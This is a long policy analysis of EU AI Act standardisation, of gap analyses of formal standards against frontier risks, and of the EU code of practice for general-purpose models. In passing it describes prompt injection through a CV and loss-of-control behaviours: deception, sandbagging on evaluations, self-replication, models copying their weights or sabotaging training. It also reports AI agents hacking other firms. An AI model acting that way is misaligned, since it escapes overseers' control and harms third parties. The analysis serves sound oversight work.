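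In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures intended to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next edition. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21's new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments.

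Skipping the formal vote saves time but weakens objectors' position. Normally, a national body can vote against the final text if the drafters have rejected its comments. Without that vote, it has to oppose the whole draft at the enquiry or wait for the next edition.

### Which standards are ready

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). It was approved in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. Providers of high-risk systems can now use it to show that they meet Article 17.

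CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements. The definition leaves out customer expectations, which ISO 9001, the general quality standard, includes.

The other main texts are less advanced:

- The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went to enquiry in May 2026. Lithuania took comments until 14 July, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026), and Germany until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).
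- The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, as CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows.
- The cybersecurity draft was open for comment in Lithuania from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026). It covers attacks on high-risk AI systems, such as tampering with training data or with pre-trained components.

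JTC 21's 2025 slides also list a framework for conformity assessment and standards on datasets, bias and computer vision. The German comment period on risk management ended seven weeks before the end of 2026, leaving little time to meet the fourth-quarter target.

The delays have already changed the law. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the digital omnibus, the legislators named late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. They postponed the high-risk obligations as follows:

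| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The obligations for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them.

### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a company, Linden, sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The ranking comes from a frontier model that another company developed and Linden accesses over the internet. Hiring is a high-risk use, so Linden has to meet the Act's requirements by December 2027. It decides to use the harmonised standards to do so.

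The enquiry draft of EN 18286 gives a good idea of the work involved, though the final standard differs in places. Linden has to define the tool's purpose and turn the law into specific requirements for accuracy, human oversight and the other subjects. Its test plans need numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result. Linden should also consider consulting people whose rights the tool could affect, such as workers in the draft's example of recruitment software.

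Linden decides that its tool must shortlist qualified applicants over 50 at least 90% as often as equally qualified younger ones. It tests 1,000 applications from each group, and the tool shortlists 400 of the younger applicants and 340 of the older ones. The ratio is

340 / 400 = 85%

so the tool fails. Linden rewrites its instructions to the model, and the tool now shortlists 380 older applicants. That brings the ratio to 95%, which is a pass. The 90% limit is Linden's own.

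The draft also has a clause on suppliers, which requires Linden to document how it chooses them, monitor their performance and verify that what they supply meets its requirements. Linden should be able to trace each version of its tool to a specific version of the model. When a new version of the model changes the tool, Linden has to review the consequences.

Now suppose the developer releases a new version that, unlike the old one, can help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. Linden repeats its test and again gets 95%. Its tool can still conform to the standard, because the new ability doesn't affect how the tool ranks applicants.

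| Subject | What Linden has to address | What remains open about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Errors and bias in the rankings | Whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Security | Attacks on the tool, including through its components | Whether a thief could copy the model from the developer |
| Human control | Whether a recruiter can overrule a ranking | Whether the developer can control the model during training and internal use |
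| New versions | Effects on the hiring tool | Whether the developer should release the version at all |

Misuse is a partial exception, because the risk-management draft requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including intentional misuse. For example, Linden should guard against an applicant hiding an instruction in a CV that tells the model to rank it first. If the tool includes a chat window, Linden may also have to consider whether someone could use it to write malware. Linden could block such requests or remove the window, but the same model would still be available through the developer's other products.

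The drafts therefore cover severe misuse only through their general wording on health and safety (step 2 of the five-step scale), and only when the misuse involves a high-risk system.

Linden can get some information from the developer. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the omnibus, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Linden can use the agreement to ask about bias in the model's training data. It would have a harder time arguing that it needs pathogen test results to comply with the rules on hiring software.

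### The case for leaving models out

Defenders of the standards can argue that they follow the structure of the Act, which has one chapter for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. The second chapter requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. On this view, standards for high-risk systems shouldn't be expected to cover the general-purpose models those systems may be built on.

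The division is also practical. Linden has no biosecurity experts and cannot retrain the model to find the most it can do. If a thousand companies build on the same model, it makes more sense for the developer to test it once than for each company to try. Supervision is divided similarly, with the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, overseeing the developer and national authorities overseeing Linden. If the developer sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool.

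This is a convincing defence of EN 18286 and the other drafts. A pathogen test does not belong in a standard for hiring software, and JTC 21 would exceed its request by adding one.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no harmonised standards yet, although Article 40 provides for them. Until one exists, providers can rely on a code of practice that the European Commission has endorsed. The Commission describes codes and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC may also write a standard for these models on their own initiative, but it could not become a harmonised standard without a Commission request.

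## Gap analyses of formal standards against frontier risks

A gap analysis compares a set of standards with a list of risks or practices and records what the standards leave out. Several gap analyses published since 2024 are relevant to frontier AI. They broadly agree that formal standards contain little written for it, but they find gaps in different places, mainly because they use different standards, risks and rules for what counts as covered.

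### Four choices that shape the answer

A gap analysis compares standards, clause by clause, with a list of risks or practices. The analyst chooses the standards, the list, and the rule for what counts as covered, and each choice can change the result.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list of AI risks for auditors, maps its risks to four IEEE standards, on transparency, data privacy, algorithmic bias and explainable AI. These four contain almost nothing on loss of control, so judging IEEE by them alone would understate its coverage. IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, addresses loss of control, at least for machines that fail to stop.

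The gaps an analysis finds depend more on which risks it lists. According to *Standardization Trends on Safety and Trustworthiness Technology for Advanced AI* (2024), SC 42 keeps a matrix that links 46 characteristics of trustworthy AI to 35 standards. The committee's work looks thorough when measured against those characteristics, but the same survey concludes that a scheme for classifying and responding to catastrophic risks is still needed. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) lists gaps in bias and in the origin and history of data, neither of which is a frontier risk. Even lists of severe harms differ. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) includes correlated bias and correlated robustness failures alongside weapons, manipulation and loss of control. SC 42 has published texts on bias and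 robustness, so it would do better against that list than against the five frontier risks.

An analyst can also look for practices instead of risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) does this for 13 documents, and 203 of the measures it lists come from NIST's *Generative AI Profile*. Some of the documents do not link their measures to any risk, so a search for practices would count those measures but a search for a specific risk, such as biological weapons, would miss them.

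The same passage can score higher or lower depending on the rule for coverage. The passage on elections in ISO/IEC 42001 reaches step 3 of the five-step scale for harmful manipulation. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a three-point rule from a project at MIT, in which "good coverage" requires an explicit description, typically several sentences long. Under that rule, the passage would probably count as minimal. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) gives the top mark only to provisions backed by enforcement, such as penalties or licensing, and no voluntary framework in that study received it for any risk.

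Classification rules can also give wrong results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sensibly excludes provisions that mention general-purpose AI only as background. But it automatically counts any provision on loss of control as being about general-purpose AI, on the grounds that narrow systems do not pose this risk. Applied to standards, that rule would classify TS 8200 as a text on general-purpose AI, even though the specification's approach fits a warehouse robot better than a software agent.

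The last choice in a gap analysis is whether people or a language model assess the texts. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, a language model rated more than 1,000 documents, as they stood on 23 March 2026. Most are US government documents, so the results provide little evidence about ISO or IEEE standards. The Initiative warns that the model tends to record coverage wherever a text uses governance language. An older version of the map carried a note that its result for "governance failure" was unusable because the model had misinterpreted the category.

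Headings can mislead human readers. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework, and points out that 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. A reader who compared only the headings would find risk assessment in all three and record no gap.

### Five developers' frameworks against four standards

Franklin scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies against 29 risks, and the average score was 0.64 out of 3. Developers' own policies scored highest on frontier risks. Anthropic's scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. These policies are therefore a natural benchmark for formal standards.

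*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) is a research memo from a team led by Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. At each step of the risk process, it compares the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, which were among the most established, with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and the medical-device standard ISO 14971. The memo does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, because risk management is only one part of a management system. This omission makes the standards look somewhat more abstract than they are, since 42001 contains requirements.

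The standards and the developers' frameworks are closest on responsibility. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable and give oversight to separate bodies. The developers name particular people or groups, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes some final decisions together with the chief executive. Most frameworks are vague about staff and money, which the standards stress. But some frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. Several also provide for outside experts or testers, whereas risk-management standards rarely include third-party testing.

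The approaches differ most in how they identify risks. ISO 31000 describes a broad search that covers sources of risk, possible events, consequences and the limits of the organisation's own knowledge. Developers mostly start from a fixed list. OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A fixed list lets developers start testing quickly, but OpenAI's criteria would exclude a danger that nobody can measure yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers typically monitor two to four risk domains and that most do not explain what they exclude. An analyst who uses those lists to judge standards will miss the same risks.

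To analyse a risk, developers rely mainly on model evaluations. They also use quick early tests to trigger deeper ones, a useful step that general standards lack. Microsoft, for example, looks for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and runs a fuller assessment if it finds them. The standards are stronger on interpreting results. They call for several techniques and an estimate of likelihood and severity, whereas developers' frameworks seldom explain how a test score translates into either. ISO 14971 also lets a manufacturer reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically checking how the differences could affect hazards. Meta and Anthropic compare new models with other models, but it is unclear whether they make an equivalent check.

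The frameworks are more definite about decisions. Meta's thresholds lead to "stop development", "do not release" or "release", while ISO 31000 leaves the organisation to choose from a range of options. Guide 51 includes evaluating the risk both before and after protective measures, which Microsoft does but most frameworks do not.

The frameworks include more specific measures than the standards do, such as misuse filters and staged release. Such measures rarely appear in ISO/IEC 23894. The standards add a plan for implementing each measure, a check that it works and a judgement on the remaining risk. Developers rarely publish such implementation plans.

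All this evidence comes from published documents. As Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge, a developer may do internally what its framework leaves out.

### Aviation's limit and capability thresholds

The memo's sharpest contrast is over how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. For a single aircraft that never landed, that would be

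1,000,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 114,155 years

Developers' thresholds are mostly qualitative. A typical threshold might be that a model gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. This specifies an ability, but not how often harm would follow or how bad it would be.

An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, an increase of 0.0009. If ten people a year would try, the model adds

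10 × 0.0009 = 0.009 successful attempts a year

If 1,000 people would try, it adds 0.9. The risk is a hundred times higher in the second case, even though the test result and the threshold are the same in both.

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain no such number either, so the aviation limit does not count in their favour. A regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set that limit for one industry with long accident records and parts that engineers can test separately. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues report that in Britain's nuclear industry a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The comparison therefore shows that frontier AI lacks limits specific to its sector, not that developers have fallen behind the general standards.

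### Open problems that involve standards

*Open Problems*, published in February 2026 with many of the same authors, takes the comparison further. The team reviewed the literature on five stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For each stage they listed unsolved problems and who should work on them. They sorted the 39 problems into three kinds:

| Kind of problem | Number |
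|---|---|
| Frontier AI does not fit, or challenges, established risk management | 19 |
| People agree on what to do but do not do it well | 12 |
| There is no scientific or technical consensus | 8 |

These numbers depend on how Ziosi and colleagues divided up the subject and are not a ranking of urgency. They warn that a topic with few listed problems may have few because it is poorly understood. They also did not treat communication, monitoring or reporting separately.

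One of the three problems that bear directly on standards is deciding where a company's responsibility ends. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation determines its role, such as AI producer, provider or customer. Google is both a producer and a provider, and a customer that retrains a model starts to resemble a producer. Such companies have no standard way to list their dependencies on one another, so each may assume that another has dealt with a danger.

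Another problem is the baseline. Many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with something else, such as a competitor's model. If ten models in a row each add 10% to the risk of the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the total risk grows by a factor of

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

Developers also use different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. The team includes standards bodies among those who should work on this.

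The third is how to add risks up. Suppose a company accepts any risk with a yearly probability below 1%, and its model poses five independent risks of 0.8% each. Every one passes, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is

1 − 0.992^5 ≈ 3.9%

Developers' frameworks mostly set limits for individual risks and leave the limit on total risk implicit. Older methods for combining risks exist, but little research has examined whether they work for frontier AI, where some risks are much harder to quantify than others.

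### An earlier comparison with product safety

In March 2024, a few months before the AI Act entered into force, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) compared AI standards with those for medical devices and functional safety. It looked mainly at whether the standards were detailed enough for someone to verify compliance.

Their example of sufficient detail is a European Commission specification for evaluating diagnostic tests for conditions such as HIV. It sets the number of experiments, who should carry out the test, what to record and the score needed to pass. They found nothing comparable for AI. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 comes fairly close because it defines five measurable levels. But the levels are not linked to a risk assessment, so a company cannot tell which one its product needs. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 call for criteria for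 acceptable risk but give no meaningful guidance on how to set them.

Pouget and Zuhdi also found that conventional risk standards are hard to apply to general-purpose models because they assume a specific intended use, along with foreseeable misuse. A model that can both give medical advice and conduct job interviews would have to meet different requirements for each. They argued that without a concrete use, discussion tends to settle on generic risks, such as hate speech or the disclosure of personal data.

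The article is good evidence that the standards of 2024 lacked verifiable detail, but weaker evidence about which frontier risks were missing, because it does not examine pathogens or loss of control.

### Five risks against 14 texts

The table below scores the main texts on the five-step scale, where 1 means a risk is absent, 2 that it is covered by general wording, 3 that it is named, 4 that it is addressed in guidance, and 5 that it is subject to an auditable requirement. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Where loss of control has two scores, the first is for a failed stop or handover and the second is for a system that resists correction.

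| Text | Status | CBRN misuse | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Published | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Published | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Published | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published | 1 | 1 | 4 / 2 | 1 | 1 |
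| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | 1 | 1 | 4 / 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Draft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Draft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IEEE 7009 | Published | 1 | 1 | 4 / 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IEEE 3378 | Approved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EN 18286 | Published | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Some of the scores need explaining:

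- TS 8200, TR 5469 and IEEE 7009 score 1 for misuse because they deal with whether a system stops or fails safely, not with what a user does with it. The 4 for TS 8200 is arguably a 5.
- TS 42119-8 stays at 2 for manipulation. The proposal mentions misinformation, but as a fault in a system's output, alongside hallucination. It scores 1 for automated research, which is neither misuse nor a faulty output.
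- The scores for TS 25568 come from its 2024 outline, which does not clearly name automated research.
- The two European texts score 1 for automated research because developing AI models is not a high-risk use under the AI Act.

The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, could add a high score, perhaps step 4 or 5, for failure to stop a system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems.

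No text reaches step 5 for any of the five risks, but measured coverage depends on how specific the wording must be. An analyst who accepts general wording could report 71% coverage, since 50 of the 70 combinations of text and risk are at step 2 or above. Coverage falls to 11%, or eight combinations, if the text must name the risk and the higher score for loss of control is used. With the lower score and without the three drafts, only one of 55 combinations meets this stricter requirement, which is harmful manipulation in ISO/IEC 42001.

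Coverage scores also don't show differences in purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both score 2 for most risks, yet *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the gap between them conceptual, because ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation and EN 18286 manages risk to people outside it. The two standards do have different aims, but the paper overstates the contrast, since ISO/IEC 42001 also covers harm to outsiders.

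### Paywalls, drafts and the people who write both

ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so outsiders often have to judge a text by its title, scope and free preview. This makes low scores less certain than high ones, because a risk missing from a one-page scope may still appear in the full text. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, mentions elections in an annex. The score for IEEE 3378 is based on its public description, and a full reading could raise it.

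Drafts are even harder to assess because, as ETUC notes, JTC 21's current projects are confidential apart from the public enquiry. How long a draft's score stays valid also depends on the draft's stage. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage, while prEN 18229-1 was only at enquiry. Committees can no longer make technical changes to a final draft, so a score for ISO/IEC 24970 should stay valid until its next revision.

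The people who know the draft standards best often help to write them. James Gealy, the second author of the Oxford memo, edits TS 42119-8. Other authors came from the Standards Council of Canada and the AI Standards Hub. Their experience makes the analysis better informed, but people who work on standards may be inclined to see a need for more of them. Zuhdi, who wrote the 2024 article with Pouget, is also an author of the memo and of *Open Problems*, so the main analyses are not independent. Agreement among the three about a gap is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate teams would be.

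### Unnamed and unmanaged risks

A risk may be under control even if no standard addresses it. Pouget and Zuhdi describe how many AI medical devices gained European approval without any AI-specific standard for them. Most had narrow uses and well-defined training data, so regulators understood them well enough to judge their safety.

The outline of TS 25568 names catastrophic threats, but its clauses on handling risks were still empty, so a company could not have used it to reduce any of those threats.

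To find out whether a risk is managed, an analyst has to check what companies do, using test results, audit records and incident reports. Several frontier developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons under their own policies, although no published text in the table names that risk. This gap matters most if a developer stops testing, because it could probably do so and keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

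## The EU code of practice for the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it lists most of the dangers that formal standards leave out.

### What signing does in law

Article 53 of the AI Act sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, mainly on documentation and copyright. Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk further duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Neither article specifies a test or a limit. Article 56 requires the AI Office to help providers and others draw up codes of practice that supply this detail. A provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

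A provider that does not sign has the same duties but must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can expect less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that use other means. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code.

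Unlike a cited harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity. If the AI Office suspected that a provider's pathogen tests were too weak, the provider could offer its adherence to the code as recognised evidence, but the AI Office would not have to presume that the provider had complied.

The Commission has not yet requested a standard that could replace the code. Under one of the recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the chapter's provisions. Work by SC 42 could therefore count towards compliance without becoming a European standard first.

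### The framework and the four named risks

The chapter consists of ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, like those several developers had already published. In it, the company explains when it will run quick tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards each level of risk would require. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to state its assumptions. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and reviews it at least once a year after releasing the model.

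Next, the signatory identifies the systemic risks of each model. It searches broadly among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever this search finds, it must also assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to develop or acquire.
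- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts also included infringements of fundamental rights in this list, but signatories now consider them only in the broad search.

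The code's definition of loss of control suits AI agents much better than the one in TS 8200, the ISO/IEC specification on controllability. A software agent that ignores some stop instructions during real work is not "out of control" under TS 8200, but under the code it clearly poses a risk of loss of control, since people cannot reliably shut it down. The possible causes the code lists include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The glossary's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

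### Evaluations and the decision to proceed

For each identified risk, the signatory describes scenarios in which harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The chapter's testing rules address many of the decisions involved in evaluating dangerous capabilities, but they do not prescribe particular tasks or the score that counts as a warning. Testers must put at least as much effort into drawing out an ability as the attackers in the scenario could, and must use techniques that reduce the chance of the model deceiving them. The drafters consider 20 business days enough time for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

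Each company sets its own warning levels, called systemic risk tiers. For each of the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable, be defined by what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

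These rules would have made it harder for Birch, the invented company, to release its model, which could help novices produce a pathogen. Birch released it because it estimated that the added risk was below its own limit. The code would require Birch to have tiers based on capabilities and a safety margin as well as a limit. A margin wide enough to cover a tenfold error in the risk estimate would put the model over the limit. Birch could choose a smaller margin or raise its limit, but it would have to justify the choice to the AI Office. Unlike an auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Office can ask for the model itself, demand safeguards or have the model withdrawn.

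### Safeguards, the model report and incidents

The chapter separates safety mitigations, which limit what a released model will do, from security mitigations, which protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and opening access in stages. For security, a signatory must at a minimum plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It must also plan for insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves off its systems or sabotage training. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt from the security commitment.

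Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. The report also contains the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see how the model behaved. A signatory generally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version on time.

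After an incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
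| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The draft ISO/IEC 25870 leaves such deadlines to law. The code covers near misses more narrowly than that draft does. If a firewall stops a model from copying itself, the code sets no deadline, although the company may have to update its model report.

The chapter reaches step 5 on the five-step coverage scale for all four specified risks, while none of the 14 formal texts clearly reaches it for any frontier risk. The AI Office can check whether a signatory has set tiers for biological misuse, tested for it and brought in outsiders. This is a weaker form of step 5 than the invented clause with a fixed pathogen test and a fixed limit, because the chapter lets the company choose both. Automated AI research reaches only step 3 as a risk in its own right. The chapter lists it as a source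 of systemic risk and requires signatories to report how they use a model to develop others, but doesn't require them to set a tier for it.

### How the chairs wrote it in nine months

The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. They published a first draft in November 2024 and a second in December. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, with a feedback survey open until the end of that month. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline but only nine months after the chairs had started.

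EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, took much longer than the code. The Commission requested it in May 2023 and cited it in October 2026, 41 months later. This comparison somewhat overstates the code's advantage in speed, because the standard's drafters began work before legislators had finished the Act.

But the procedures also differ. The code's chairs read the comments and decided what to change, and no national delegation voted on the result. Standards committees have to work through objections one by one. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports more than 1,300 comments on one committee draft of JTC 21's risk-management standard and over 1,100 on the quality-management draft. Experts then held many meetings to resolve them. This is slow, but it protects objectors in a way that the code's process did not.

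### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the French firm LINAGORA, are much smaller. The safety chapter is relevant only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk. The chairs assumed there would be 5 to 15 providers of such models. They warned that the compute threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on frontier models.

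Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories.

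### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers began to apply in August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand information, access to models and risk-reduction measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the first choice, with formal powers in reserve.

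The AI Office soon used its formal powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

By then the AI Office also had an incident to deal with. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. His complaint suggests that officials were not the first to know, but it does not prove that OpenAI missed the code's deadline, since a company can publish a blog post within the five days the code allows after a breach is discovered.

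Pressure on the developers grew during the autumn. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told providers to get their models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A month later, Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to the summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports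 that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Signatories discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can improve risk assessments. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks. These clauses allow a company to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The safety chapter doesn't mention such clauses, so this guidance settles a question the drafters had left open, without redrafting the code.

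### Speed against precision, consensus and reach

Supporters see the chapter as proof that frontier risks can be written into rules quickly. Its chairs called it the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the "clearest articulation to date" of what the EU expects from frontier developers. Most leading Western developers accepted it within weeks. They already had some of the practices in place. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares these existing practices with the third draft, measure by measure.

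The chapter would not pass as a formal standard as written. For example, it requires signatories to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust", an unverifiable phrase of the kind that ISO and IEC ban. Much else depends on what is "appropriate" or "state of the art". The code prescribes no risk tiers, so the evaluation group METR had to supply its own in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). One is a cyber tier, which a model reaches if it solves half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. A company could choose 20 hours instead and still follow the code.

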